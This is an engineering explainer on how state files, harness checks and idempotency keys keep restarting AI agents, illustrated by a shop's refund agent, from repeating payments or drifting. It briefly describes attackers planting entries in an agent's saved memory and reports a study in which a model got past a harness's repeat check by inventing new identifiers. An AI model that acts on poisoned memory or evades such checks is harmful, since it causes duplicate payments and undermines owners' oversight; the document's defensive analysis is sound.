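# State Files as a Control on AI Agents That Restart at Every Run

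## Agents that begin each run with no memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, and ordinary code carries them out. Many agents work in short runs. A timer or an outside event starts the agent, it works for a few minutes, and its process ends. The next run is a new process, and the model starts it with no information about earlier work unless something outside the model recorded it. The record is usually simple, such as a text file, a database row, or a list of past events. A good record lets the agent continue where it stopped, but if the record is bad or missing, the agent may repeat an action it has already taken, such as paying a bill.

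A *run* is one invocation of the agent, from the trigger that starts it until its process ends. The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model. It starts runs, builds the prompt, executes the model's tool calls and saves results. A *state file* is any record outside the model that later runs read, including a database row. A *side effect* is a change the agent makes in the outside world, such as a payment or a sent message. An agent is *stateless* if it keeps nothing in its own memory between runs.

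Suppose an agent at a small online shop runs every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, to read the support mailbox and pay refunds. A customer opens ticket 1042, asking for $40 back on a broken lamp, and the 9:30 a.m. run pays it. The 10:00 run finds the same message in the mailbox. If nothing shows that the refund was paid, this run has the same reasons to pay it as the 9:30 run had. In the worst case, the shop pays the $40 refund 48 times in a day, for a total of $1,920.

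### From cron jobs to loop scripts

Starting a program from scratch on a schedule is an old practice. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes cron as a common Unix utility that launches arbitrary jobs at times or intervals the user sets. A cron job that depends on what happened yesterday has always had to read that information from somewhere. A scheduler can also start the same scheduled run more than once. In the documentation for its hosted scheduler, Google Cloud promises "at least once" delivery, warns that repeats may happen in rare circumstances, and tells developers to make sure they do no harm. So the refund agent might run twice at 9:30, which is a separate problem from its lack of memory between the 9:30 and 10:00 runs.

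In 2025 programmers began putting coding agents inside equally simple loops. The best-known script comes from Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, who named the technique after the character in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form it is one line of shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line reads a prompt from a file, hands it to a coding agent, and repeats this forever, with no timer, each time the agent exits. Each run gets a new *context window*, the limited text a language model can take into account at one time. Huntley insists on one task per run because he had only about 170,000 tokens of window and found that results got worse the more of it he used. Information carries over between runs in the project's files, which hold the code, the specifications, and a prioritized to-do list that each run reads and updates.

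*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a fuller version. The script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and any saved notes, calls the agent, runs tests, appends a record of the run to a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and starts over. The harness stores most of the memory between runs, and the model receives only what the harness gives it.

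According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), Huntley showed the loop at a meetup in June 2025 and published it in July, and it went viral in the last weeks of the year. By then Anthropic had released an official plugin, *Ralph Loop*, which intercepts the agent's attempt to end its session and feeds it the same prompt again. The plugin disappointed Dex, who thought the point of the technique was to split work into small pieces with independent context windows, not to run forever. His own team eventually moved such loops to a nightly cron job because they considered one small refactor every morning better than none or fifty.

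Vendors now sell ready-made agents that begin each run with no memory. With the scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, a clock, an HTTP call from another program (usually a webhook) or a GitHub event can start a run. Each run normally opens a new session and makes a new clone of the code repository, and two updates to the same proposed code change produce two independent sessions. The documentation therefore states that the saved prompt must be self-contained.

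One example in the documentation is a weeknight job that reads the issues "opened since the last run" and labels them. A new session starts without the time of the last run, so the agent has to work it out from the schedule, from labels already on the issues, or from a record that somebody keeps. The built-in run history only partly helps, because "succeeded" just means that the session ended without a reported failure. To find out whether the work got done, the user has to open the transcript.

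Some scheduled agents keep their context between runs. OpenAI's *Automations* documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes standalone automations, which start fresh runs, and thread automations, which return to the same conversation on a schedule and keep its context. jxnl.co (2026) treats the choice between them as the first decision in setting up scheduled work. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, has a built-in check that runs every 30 minutes, the same interval as the refund agent. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, the check runs inside the agent's main conversation by default, but a user can have it start from a fresh context. Anthropic's `/loop` command repeats a prompt within one open session and expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

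### The three inputs to a run

HumanLayer's *12 Factor Agents* shows how a run works in a few lines of code. The context starts with only the event that triggered the run, such as a user's message, a cron job or a webhook. The program calls the model to get the next step, appends the answer to the context, executes the step and appends the result. It repeats this until the model's answer is "done". The context is held in the memory of one process, so when that process ends, everything is lost except what the harness or the agent has written down elsewhere.

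That gives a simple relation. Number the runs t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let p be the fixed prompt, s(t) the saved state at the start of run t, and o(t) what the run observes now: the event that started it, the mailbox, the results of its tool calls. Then

(actions in run t, s(t+1)) = F(p, s(t), o(t))

F stands for the model's weights and the harness code, which stay the same from run to run unless someone updates them. F need not be deterministic, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The model also gathers o(t) over the course of the run and sees only what it looks for, so its early choices affect what it observes later. The relation still holds in both cases. CodeSignal's *Triggering Agents from Anywhere* summarizes a similar idea from HumanLayer's list as the "stateless reducer", in which each step takes in state and produces new state.

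The relation is useful because of what it leaves out, including conversations with earlier runs. Suppose the shop's owner tells the 12:00 run in a chat that the supplier will replace broken lamps and that refunds on them should stop. If nobody puts this into the prompt, the state file or some other place where the next run will look, the 12:30 run has the same inputs as if the owner had said nothing. A better model may guess well or check with the owner, but it cannot recover a fact that is in neither its inputs nor its weights.

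The relation also holds for a thread that continues from run to run. In that case, s(t) is the conversation transcript, a very large state file that nobody edited and that eventually outgrows the context window.

Whoever controls s(t) can therefore also inspect and steer the next run. A person who reads the file before the 10:00 run knows everything the agent's saved past will contribute to it, and can change what the run does by editing a line. Vendors advertise this control. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export and manage. OpenClaw attaches a short private text called scratch to each scheduled job, includes it in every run of that job, and gives the owner commands to read, replace or delete it.

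Whoever controls s(t) shares control of the run with the customers who write to the mailbox, because they supply part of o(t). The agent often helps determine s(t+1) too. An OpenClaw job, for example, can update its own scratch during a run. People can also overlook part of the state. Anthropic's scheduled tasks cache the result of the script that installs a run's tools, so a new session can begin in an environment left by an earlier setup. If that environment can affect a run, it belongs in s(t), even if the designer doesn't call it state.

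### Repeating and drifting

The record is meant to prevent two failures. An agent *repeats* when it redoes finished work or a side effect, such as when the shop's agent pays for the same lamp at 9:30 and again at 10:00. An agent *drifts* when it gradually moves away, over many runs, from the goal or the facts its owner gave it. For example, if the shop's rule is to refund broken goods, the agent might after three hundred runs be refunding goods that customers merely dislike.

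Finished work leaves records that a later run can check. The 10:00 run, for example, could look up the $40 with the payment provider, using o(t) in place of s(t) in the relation. Huntley's experience counts against relying on such checks to prevent repeats. His loop was building a programming language, and all the finished code was in the repository, yet runs commonly searched the code, missed an existing feature, and built it again. He added an instruction to search before making changes and not to assume that anything was missing, and he calls this unreliability of search the Achilles' heel of the technique. Someone can delete a duplicate function, but a duplicate payment costs money and may mean writing to the customer.

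Drift can enter through anything that one run writes and the next run reads and rewrites. The fixed prompt cannot drift, because every run receives the same text. Osmani describes how the agent's original goal usually becomes a summary, then a summary of that summary, and becomes less accurate each time. Huntley saw his to-do list go completely off track, threw it out several times, and had fresh runs write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. This worked because the specifications were separate from the list, so the runs could still check the code against them.

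So the record's relation to the two failures is lopsided. Against repeating, a record helps more or less by existing, provided it is accurate and the run consults it. With drifting it depends. A record that preserves the owner's noon decision about lamps keeps the 12:30 run on course, but a record that every run paraphrases is itself the channel through which the agent wanders. (Notes that agents write for themselves are the hard case.)

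### For and against a full reset

A cautious designer might save no state between runs, so that mistakes cannot carry forward. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, describes an agent that resets after every task as safe only "in a narrow sense" and useless for work that extends over time. It is safe in that sense because any false belief it forms during a task is lost at the reset, so the designer has only one episode to reason about. The agent is well behaved if the current prompt is clean and it has authority for its current tool calls.

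A reset clears the agent's information but does not undo its actions, so $40 paid by mistake stays paid. A reset also confines an error to one run only if the cause was specific to that run, such as a chance misreading. If the cause is in the prompt or the mailbox, every run encounters it again. A forged email that fools the 9:30 run and stays in the inbox may well also fool the 10:00 run, and an agent with no record can't tell that it has seen the email before.

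A separate argument for resets is that they improve performance. Anthropic's engineering post on harnesses for long coding jobs reports that models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills, and that some begin wrapping up early as they approach what they treat as its limit. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent, with a structured handoff of state and next steps, addressed both problems. Summarizing the conversation in place did not reliably do so, because the agent did not start fresh. Resets used more tokens and added delay and complexity, and the handoff had to contain enough for the next agent to continue. This argument also becomes outdated quickly as models change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the resets, but Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, and Anthropic dropped them from that harness and ran one continuous session. The case for using resets to contain errors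 should therefore not depend on the performance results.

Ding and colleagues grant that retained state lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt without retraining, but they also describe how an attacker can plant an entry during one ordinary interaction that can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Filtering the current prompt does not help, because the harmful entry is already in the saved state. Accidental errors also persist. Huntley found only after a month that one of his specification files defined the same keyword twice, for two opposing purposes, and that the agent had wasted time on it in run after run.

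How bad this is depends on whether anyone can undo the damage, and the survey's findings are not encouraging. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 offer a mechanism for rolling back decisions based on saved state, and none reports how well recovery worked after corruption. They call these counts scoping estimates, though they searched deliberately for such work. They also consider the objection that rollback is rare because most agent state is disposable, so a wrong preference can simply be overwritten. They accept this for disposable state, but a list of paid refunds is not disposable.

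Saving nothing is risky for the refund agent because it could lead to the second payment at 10:00. If the agent saves everything, it could follow one mistaken line, such as a note that a certain customer's refunds need no checking, in every later run. The obvious compromise is to discard the context window after each run and keep a short file. Errors in the file will still persist, but the owner can read all of it before the next run, whereas nobody will read the transcripts of 1,440 runs a month.

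## What the state file holds and what a run does with it

A short file can hold everything the refund agent needs from earlier runs. The complete file below is from a Friday morning, after the 9:30 run refunded the broken lamp on ticket 1042. It uses YAML, a plain-text data format in which `#` starts a comment, and the comments mark who writes each field.

```yaml
schema_version: 3                    # harness
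revision: 412                        # harness
goal: >                              # owner; the harness only copies it
  Refund goods that arrived broken. Do not refund goods
  that the customer merely dislikes.
mailbox_position: 20817              # harness
handled_tickets: [1037, 1038, 1039, 1041, 1042]    # harness
open_items:
  - ticket: 1040                     # harness
    amount: 25                       # harness, from the order records
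    stage: waiting_for_photo         # model proposes, harness checks
    check_after: 2026-12-07          # harness
    note: "Vase arrived cracked. Asked for a photo."    # model
last_successful_run: 2026-12-04T09:33:00-05:00     # harness
spent_today: {date: 2026-12-04, amount: 40}        # harness
```

No standard prescribes these fields, and an agent that watches servers would need others. The division of labor between harness and model applies more widely. The harness writes whatever it can count or look up, and the model writes only what requires reading, such as what a customer wants. If the model kept the day's total, an addition error would change how much money the agent could pay out. The comments are only a convention, though, unless something stops the model from editing the file directly.

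### The fields

`schema_version` identifies the file's format. Suppose version 4 switches amounts from dollars to cents. A harness that still expects version 3 would read the vase's 2500 as $2,500, unless it checked the version first and refused to run. OpenClaw raised its shared database to schema 30 for a similar reason. An older copy of the program could otherwise have run new jobs while ignoring their rules on execution and delivery. OpenClaw tells owners who want to return to an older version to restore a backup rather than lower the number by hand.

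`revision` goes up by one at every save. If a run loaded revision 412 and finds 413 on disk when it is ready to save, another run has saved since then, and its own save should fail.

`goal` could stay in the fixed prompt, but keeping it in the state file lets the owner change it in the same place as everything else, for example by adding at noon that refunds on broken lamps should stop. The text must then reach the next run without passing through the model, which might paraphrase it, so the harness copies it character for character.

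`mailbox_position` is the number of the last message that the harness has taken in. It moves forward when a message becomes an open item, not when the agent settles the request, so a run that works on one ticket doesn't lose the others. `handled_tickets` lists the tickets that the shop has paid or refused. The file needs both fields. If the lamp's buyer writes at 11:00 to ask where the money is, `mailbox_position` shows that the message is new, but `handled_tickets` includes ticket 1042, so the harness will let the model answer but not pay.

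The list of handled tickets keeps growing, and at 20 tickets a day it reaches 7,300 ticket numbers in a year. Code can search that list instantly, but a model should not have to read it. The harness therefore keeps the state file separate from the prompt and passes the model only the part of the file that the current job needs.

Each entry in `open_items` has a stage, showing how far the request has got, and a date on which the harness should look at it again even if nobody has written. `spent_today` stores a date with the amount. When the harness finds yesterday's date there, it resets the amount to zero, without a special run at midnight.

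`last_successful_run` depends on a definition of success, which here means that the run reached its final save. If the 9:30 run crashes before that save, the field keeps the 9:00 run's time, and the owner can see the gap. A job that has to cover everything new "since the last run", like the issue-labeling job in Anthropic's documentation, needs this value. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe a more detailed history that records separately whether a job ran, whether its result reached the recipient, and whether the whole request was complete.

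A designer could save less than this. Hermes, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, has a setting called continuity, which puts a job's most recent output into its next prompt. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* recommends it for jobs such as a news search that would otherwise report the same stories again. A run with nothing to report leaves the saved output in place. This suits a news search but saves too little for refunds. The 10:00 run's prompt would include the 9:30 run's report about the lamp, but if the 10:00 run reported only on a vase, the 10:30 run's prompt would not mention the lamp.

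### One run in order

At 9:48 the vase's buyer sends the photo, as message 20818. At 10:00 the timer starts a new run, and the harness goes through these steps:

```
state = load("state.yaml")
validate(state)                 # on failure: alert the owner, exit
add_new_messages(state)         # new mail becomes or updates open items
if nothing_due(state): exit     # no model call
item = choose_one(state)
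act(item)                       # the model decides, the harness pays
verify(item)                    # ask the payment provider
save(state)                     # revision 412 becomes 413
exit
```

Hermes follows nearly the same order. Every 60 seconds it loads its list of jobs, compares each job's next run time with the clock, starts a fresh session for each job that is due, runs the prompt, delivers the answer, and updates the job's record.

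The harness checks that the state file parses, that it uses a schema version the harness supports, that no field is missing, and that no ticket is both open and handled. The harness should also check that the run can do its work. Before Hermes builds an agent, it confirms that the model provider's key and the credentials for delivering the result are available. If either is missing, it marks the job as blocked, sends one alert instead of one every minute, and makes no model call.

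A run must be able to write to the record as well as read it. According to Nous Research, Hermes does not run a job if it cannot record the run, for instance because the disk is full, which prevents double runs after the disk recovers. The refund agent needs the same rule. Without it, if the 10:00 run could read the file but not write to it, it would refund the vase and leave ticket 1040 open, and the 10:30 run would find the photo and refund the vase again.

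Next the harness checks which items are due. An item is due if a new message has arrived on its ticket or its `check_after` date has come. The item for ticket 1040 is due because message 20818 belongs to that ticket. If several items are due, the harness takes the oldest and leaves the rest for later runs, which keeps the context window small, as in Huntley's loop. This also limits the agent to settling at most 48 items a day, since there are 48 runs a day. A shop with 60 requests a day would fall 12 further behind every day, unless the harness starts another run as soon as one ends.

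The harness calls the model only at this point. The prompt contains the goal, the entry for ticket 1040 and the customer's messages. The model classifies the vase in the photo as broken and proposes a $25 refund. The harness compares the amount with the entry and adds it to the day's total, bringing it to $65. Suppose the harness's settings, which are outside the state file, cap refunds at $200 a day. The total is within the cap, so the harness sends the payment. The same cap would have stopped the runaway lamp refund after five payments, at $200 instead of $1,920.

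To verify the result, the harness asks the payment provider whether a $25 refund for that order exists. It does not take the model's word for it. Hermes relies more on the model here. It counts an agent's run as failed if the program breaks, through an exception, a timeout or an unreachable model, or if the agent puts a failure marker on the first line of its answer. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished goes into the history as a success. (Hermes does give a separate status to a run that finished but whose message never arrived.)

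The run then saves revision 413. The mailbox position becomes 20818, ticket 1040 moves to the handled list, the day's spending becomes $65, and the time of the last successful run becomes 10:02. The process then exits. If it dies after the payment but before the save, the file still lists ticket 1040 as open. Preventing this requires more than a single save at the end of the run.

### Stopping before the model call

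At 10:30 there is no new mail and no open item, so the harness finds nothing due and exits without calling the model. If the shop has work for ten of its 48 daily runs, this check saves 38 model calls a day.

Safety is a better reason than cost for not calling the model. A model that starts with instructions about refunds and access to a mailbox may search for a refund to make and find the lamp message, which is still there. Careful wording in the prompt lowers the risk of a mistaken refund, but a run that never calls the model avoids it entirely.

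An early stop also makes retries simple. When a network fault ends a recurring Hermes job before its first model call, the scheduler tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Nous Research says this is safe because such a run cannot have duplicated a side effect. After a model call, ruling that out requires checking what the model did. It therefore makes sense to run every check that ordinary code can do before calling the model.

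However, the check can miss work if its rule is incomplete. If the entry for the vase had no `check_after` date and the customer never sent a photo, nothing would ever be due, and the request would wait forever without an error. Ordinary code can also detect a new message but can't reliably tell whether it matters, so advertising would still trigger model calls. Hermes lets the owner attach a script to a job, and the script can end the run without calling the model. This helps when a few lines of code can determine whether the model is needed.

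The harness should log each early exit and its reason in a log separate from the state file. Otherwise, an afternoon when every run exits early looks the same as one when the scheduler has stopped. Hermes addresses the stopped scheduler by labeling a job overdue once it is more than 15 minutes past its next run time.

### Six questions about a saved item

It is tempting to treat every line of the file alike, because they all sit in the same place. Ding and colleagues propose six questions that separate them. Their survey covers the refund agent even though it works only in short runs, because their definition turns on whether saved state affects later actions, not on whether the program runs continuously. They write an item of state as a record

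s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

where v is the value, a its authority, c its scope, m its mutability, p its provenance, r its recoverability, k its actionability, and τ a logical timestamp, which places the item in order relative to others. Most lines in the example file contain only v. The table applies the questions to two of them, the number 1042 in the list of handled tickets and the model's note about the vase as it stood at 9:33.

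| Question | `1042` in `handled_tickets` | The note on ticket 1040 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: what permits it to influence an action? | Harness code that refuses to pay a listed ticket | Nothing explicit; the model reads it and may act on it |
| Scope: which user, task, tool or period is it for? | Payments on one ticket | One ticket, if the harness shows it only to runs on that ticket |
| Mutability: can anyone revise, replace or lock it? | The harness only adds entries | Any run on the ticket can rewrite it |
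| Provenance: what source, time and changes produced it? | The payment provider's confirmation, which the bare number does not show | A customer's email in the model's paraphrase |
| Recoverability: can anyone undo it and the decisions it caused? | The owner can delete it and reopen the ticket | The owner can delete it, but cannot easily find payments it influenced |
| Actionability: what kind of thing is it? | A policy: do not pay again | Evidence, as long as nobody reads it as an instruction |

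Suppose a run changes the note in the last row to "Regular customer, no photo needed." The field still holds text, but that text now works as a policy that neither the owner nor the harness has approved. Ding and colleagues argue that the more directly an item leads to action, the stronger its authority, provenance and recoverability should be. The example file does the opposite, with hardly any protection for the note, which could help cause a payment, and the most for an entry that can only prevent one.

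An error in the handled list can also do harm. If the harness lists a ticket by mistake, a customer with broken goods gets no money and no later run looks at the request. Storing the payment reference and the time beside each ticket number would let the owner check an entry against the provider's records. The note could also carry the number of the message it came from. Ding and colleagues observe that provenance often supplies the evidence for authority. Neither addition takes much work, but the message number shows only where a claim came from and can't prove that it is true.

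Designers will find less prior work to draw on for some of these questions than for others. Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 address mutability, the most common of the six, and 72 address authority, the least common.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat in July and October 2026

OpenClaw's half-hourly check, called the heartbeat, illustrates most of these choices, and the project redesigned it during 2026. According to OpenClaw's documentation in July, the checklist was an ordinary file named HEARTBEAT.md in the agent's workspace. The owner could edit it, and so could the agent if asked. The file could contain free text for the model and a block of tasks for the harness to parse, each with a name, an interval and a prompt. One example had the agent check the inbox every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. The harness put only the tasks that were due into the prompt, and if none was due,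 it skipped the model call and logged the reason.

OpenClaw kept the time of each task's last run outside the file, in the session's saved state. The harness updated that time only after a run had completed its normal reply, and a skipped run did not count. A run that crashed halfway therefore left its task due, and a later run would do it again. This is sensible for reading a calendar, but it risks paying a refund twice. Hermes instead records an attempt before the work starts, and if the process stops with the outcome unknown, it does not automatically rerun that attempt. The owner may then have to deal with a missed task instead of a repeated one.

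The default prompt told the agent to follow the file strictly and added: "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." The October version kept this sentence, although the documentation had called the default prompt intentionally broad in July and now called it intentionally narrow. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that the sentence keeps a default installation quiet, so that the agent does not go over stale conversation again. The agent needed an instruction like this because the heartbeat ran by default in its main conversation, which contained all the old requests. A fresh session removes them from the input, which is more reliable than asking the model to ignore them.

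A fresh session also uses far fewer tokens. OpenClaw estimated in both July and October that a run uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and about 2,000 to 5,000 without it. At 48 runs a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens with the history and 96,000 to 240,000 without it. But the owner has to write down whatever the check needs from the conversation.

OpenClaw skipped the run if HEARTBEAT.md existed but held nothing except blank lines, comments, headings or empty checkboxes. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do. The October version applied the same rules to the new checklist. The distinction makes some sense, because an owner who empties a list has probably done so on purpose, while a missing list may just mean that nobody has set one up. For the refund agent, however, a missing file should stop the run, because the list of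 paid tickets is gone and a model deciding for itself what to do could pay all of them again.

The redesign in version 2026.8.1 moved the checklists into a database, turned the heartbeat's tasks into separate jobs, and stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md at runtime. Owners who had that file needed to run a migration command, which preserved each old task's interval and the time of its last run. In the October documentation, the checklist is the scratch text of the heartbeat's own job and can be up to 256 KiB long, though OpenClaw advises keeping it tiny. A line in it that looks like a schedule no longer schedules anything. Jobs that come due together can still share one model turn.

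According to OpenClaw, separate jobs give each recurring check "its own cadence, enable/disable state, and run history". The OpenClaw release notes also list other benefits of managing heartbeats this way, including that failed work stays visible, that the owner can retry it, and that queued wake-ups survive busy periods. In July, one text file held both advice for a model and settings for a parser, so an edit meant for one could affect the other. The October design separates them, but it makes the checklist a little harder to find, because the owner now has to print it with a command and it does not appear in the ordinary lists of jobs and runs.

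By November OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism and turned its checks into ordinary jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, each job has its own schedule, context, delivery policy and history. Skipping an empty checklist became a setting on each job. Setup creates one default check and keeps a receipt for it even if the owner deletes the job, so a restart does not bring the job back. The migration also removed a filter that had suppressed duplicate heartbeat messages. OpenClaw warns that owners may now receive the same update more than once, and advises anyone who relied on the filter to review the migrated jobs' delivery settings.

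## How a run avoids repeating an earlier run's actions

The run described above saves only after paying, so a crash or restart between the two steps leaves a paid ticket listed as open. If it saved first, a crash could instead leave an unpaid ticket listed as closed.

### Where the process can die

The table shows what happens to the lamp refund at each point of failure, both for a harness that adds ticket 1042 to the handled list after paying and for one that adds it before.

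| When the process dies | The $40 | List updated after paying | List updated before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the request leaves | Has not moved | The next run pays, correctly | The customer never gets the money |
| After the request leaves, before a confirmation arrives | May have moved, may move soon, or may never move | The next run may pay twice | The customer may never get the money |
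| After the confirmation, before the final save | Has moved | The next run pays twice | No error |
| After the final save | Has moved | No error | No error |

Engineers call the first design *at-least-once* because it retries until the file shows success. They call the second *at-most-once*. OpenClaw's July heartbeat used at-least-once for its tasks, and Hermes uses at-most-once when an attempt ends with an unknown outcome.

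Suppose a busier shop pays one refund in every run, and 1% of runs fail between the payment and the save. At 48 runs a day, the shop makes 48 × 0.01 = 0.48 double payments a day, or about 14 a month. At $40 each, it loses $576 a month. If the harness saves first and the same 1% of runs fail before the payment, about 14 customers a month get no refund. The 1% is illustrative, and a healthy server would fail less often. Saving right after the confirmation instead of at the end of the run shortens the gap between payment and save but can't eliminate it.

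The gap remains because no single write can change both the file and the money, which are in separate systems. If the shop paid refunds in store credit and kept the balances in the same database as the agent's state, one transaction could update both or neither. But a card refund happens on someone else's computer, so the shop's database transaction can't include it. Brooker (2014), writing about queues that promise to process each task exactly once, knew of no nice solution "for all side effects" and suspected that none exists. His simplest practical answer was to make tasks *idempotent*, so that repeating one changes nothing further. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, unlike turning it up by one degree, which raises the setting again each time.

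### Recording the intention, the key and the outcome

A payment becomes safe to repeat if the provider can recognize the repeat. The harness sends an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the receiver carry out a request once even if it arrives twice. It also saves twice, once on each side of the payment:

```
item.refund = {key: "order-7731/lamp-1", amount: 40, outcome: none}
save(state)                              # the intention
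answer = provider.refund(item.refund)    # the key goes with the request
item.refund.outcome = answer.id
save(state)                              # the outcome
```

The harness has to write the first save to disk before it sends the request. At the start of every new run, it looks for saved intentions that have no recorded outcome. If it finds one, it asks the provider whether a refund with that key exists. If so, the harness records the outcome. If not, it sends the saved request with the same key and amount, without calling the model. This is the first request the provider receives if the earlier process stopped before sending anything. The harness should also count intended payments toward the daily cap. Otherwise, a crash could leave a payment that was already sent out of the total, and later payments could exceed the cap.

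An agent needs the key even if it can ask the provider whether a refund went through, as Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* Suppose a refund request times out. It may have been lost, or it may be sitting in the provider's queue and go through later. Until it does, every lookup shows no refund in either case. An agent that relies on lookups must eventually pay again if the request was lost, or the customer never gets the money. If the request was only delayed, and the delay is long enough, the agent pays again then too, and the customer receives $80. A key prevents this because the late original and the repeat carry the same identifier, so only one of them can take effect.

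Li also measured how often this happens, in 25,930 test episodes with nine recent models and six simulated services. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked for the write before retrying. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated it in 56%. In a third test, the network delivered one request twice and reported success, and the duplication rate was 74%. The models saw no error in that test, so only a key sent with the first request could have prevented the duplicate.

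Waiting before the lookup works if the provider guarantees a short limit on delays. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, Li's agents reached 99% success by waiting two minutes, where success meant completing every action and duplicating none. With delays spread between 40 seconds and two hours, they reached 84% by waiting a full hour. Of those delays, 82% ended within an hour and 62% within 15 minutes, so perhaps a quarter of such requests would still be pending after the half hour between two refund runs. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them, success under the same delays was 94%, without a long wait.

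A key does not make every retry safe. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) considers a retry justified when either the receiver guarantees that the same request with the same key cannot take effect twice, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A lookup that finds nothing meets neither condition, unless the receiver guarantees that lookups also cover requests still in progress. The guarantee for a key also lasts only as long as the receiver stores it, which is 24 hours in the paper's test. If the refund agent crashes on Friday evening and the owner restarts it on Monday, a provider with that limit will have deleted Friday's key, and resending the request could pay the refund twice. The harness therefore saves the time of the intention, and once the key is too old, it accepts only a definite answer from the provider or the owner.

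### Why the model should not choose the key

An ordinary program usually sends the same request when it retries, but a language model writes the request anew and may change the wording, the amount or the identifier. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint from before a bank transfer that had already gone through. The agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the simulated bank treated it as new. The transfer was duplicated in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues also collected reports of repeated tool calls and similar problems from users of twelve agent frameworks, including repeated charges and emails. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, does not guarantee identical output, because small rounding differences on the hardware can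 change the text.

Agents also repeat actions when nobody injects a fault. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications, such as shopping and mail, that agents operate by writing code. In these runs, 1,897 blocks of code failed after making at least one call to change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made those calls again. Many of the repeats did no harm. From a sample in which database records confirmed that the failed block had changed something, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries left the user with a harmful result (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample were duplicates. Only 9 of the sample's 200 episodes come from models released in 2026, so the rate for current agents could well be lower.

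The same study also let the model supply the identifiers. In 17 episodes with a small local model, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code. The harness flagged a repeat of finished work three times, and each time the model got past the check by using a new identifier. Li's results look much better. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats of in-flight requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. But Li's models were mostly stronger, and they retried within one conversation, where they could still see the old key. The 10:00 refund run starts without the 9:30 run's conversation, so it can reuse that run's key only if the file contains it.

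A model can fail to retry safely even when the valid key is in view. Liu and Lu's team showed models a valid key together with an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna made the safe retry in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Keeping the choice away from the model takes less work than testing every label.

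The harness could instead compute the key from the content of the request, so that identical requests get identical keys. But if the request includes a reason that the model wrote, "lamp arrived broken" and "broken on arrival" produce different keys, and the payment is made twice. If the harness leaves out the free text, two legitimate requests can get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that content keys would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes, such keys would also have matched writes that the task required, for instance when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and had to put the same product back.

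Suppose the customer on ticket 1042 bought two lamps, and the second one is also broken. A key made from the ticket number would block a refund the customer is owed, and so would the `handled_tickets` list in the example file. Adding the amount to the key wouldn't help, since both refunds are for $40, so the key has to identify the debt itself. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay a hotel deposit a second time under a new provider key. The system refuses the payment or refers it for checking, because it tracks the deposit itself and a payment for it already exists.

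The refund agent can take its list of debts from the order records. When a message becomes an open item, before any model call, the harness creates one key for each unit on the order: `order-7731/lamp-1` and `order-7731/lamp-2`. The model reports which lamp broke, and the harness looks up the key. The handled list then records these keys instead of whole tickets, so the second lamp can get its own refund. Once the harness has saved an intention, the amount can't change either. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, returns the original charge if a request repeats a key with the same details, and an error if the details differ. Resending a saved request for $40 would therefore succeed, but a request for $35 from a new model call would fail.

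Keys still cannot catch a wrong action that the agent takes for the first time. If the customer asks where the money for the lamp is, and the model takes this as a report about the second lamp, the harness will refund a lamp that works, because the payment is new and its key is valid and unused. A third of the harmful recoveries in AppWorld were of this general type, where the agent deleted something or made a wrong change for the first time. Creating keys from the order limits the loss, since the customer cannot receive more refunds than there were lamps.

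### Receivers without keys or lookups

Many services an agent might call don't accept an idempotency key. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, has no standard field for such a key or for a way to look up an earlier call. Individual tools can still accept a key as an ordinary input, so a developer has to check each one. The protocol also lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but this is an unenforced hint. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools offered through the protocol and found that about 26% carried no hints of any kind. The share rises to 47% when one publisher that accounts for nearly half the survey is excluded.

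Sometimes the harness can use an action that is naturally idempotent. Marking a ticket as "refunded" twice does no harm, whereas adding a comment twice leaves two comments. Li's simulated billing service treats refunds as naturally idempotent, as a real one might when asked to refund a particular charge in full. Partial refunds lack this protection because a second request to refund $40 of an $80 charge is valid.

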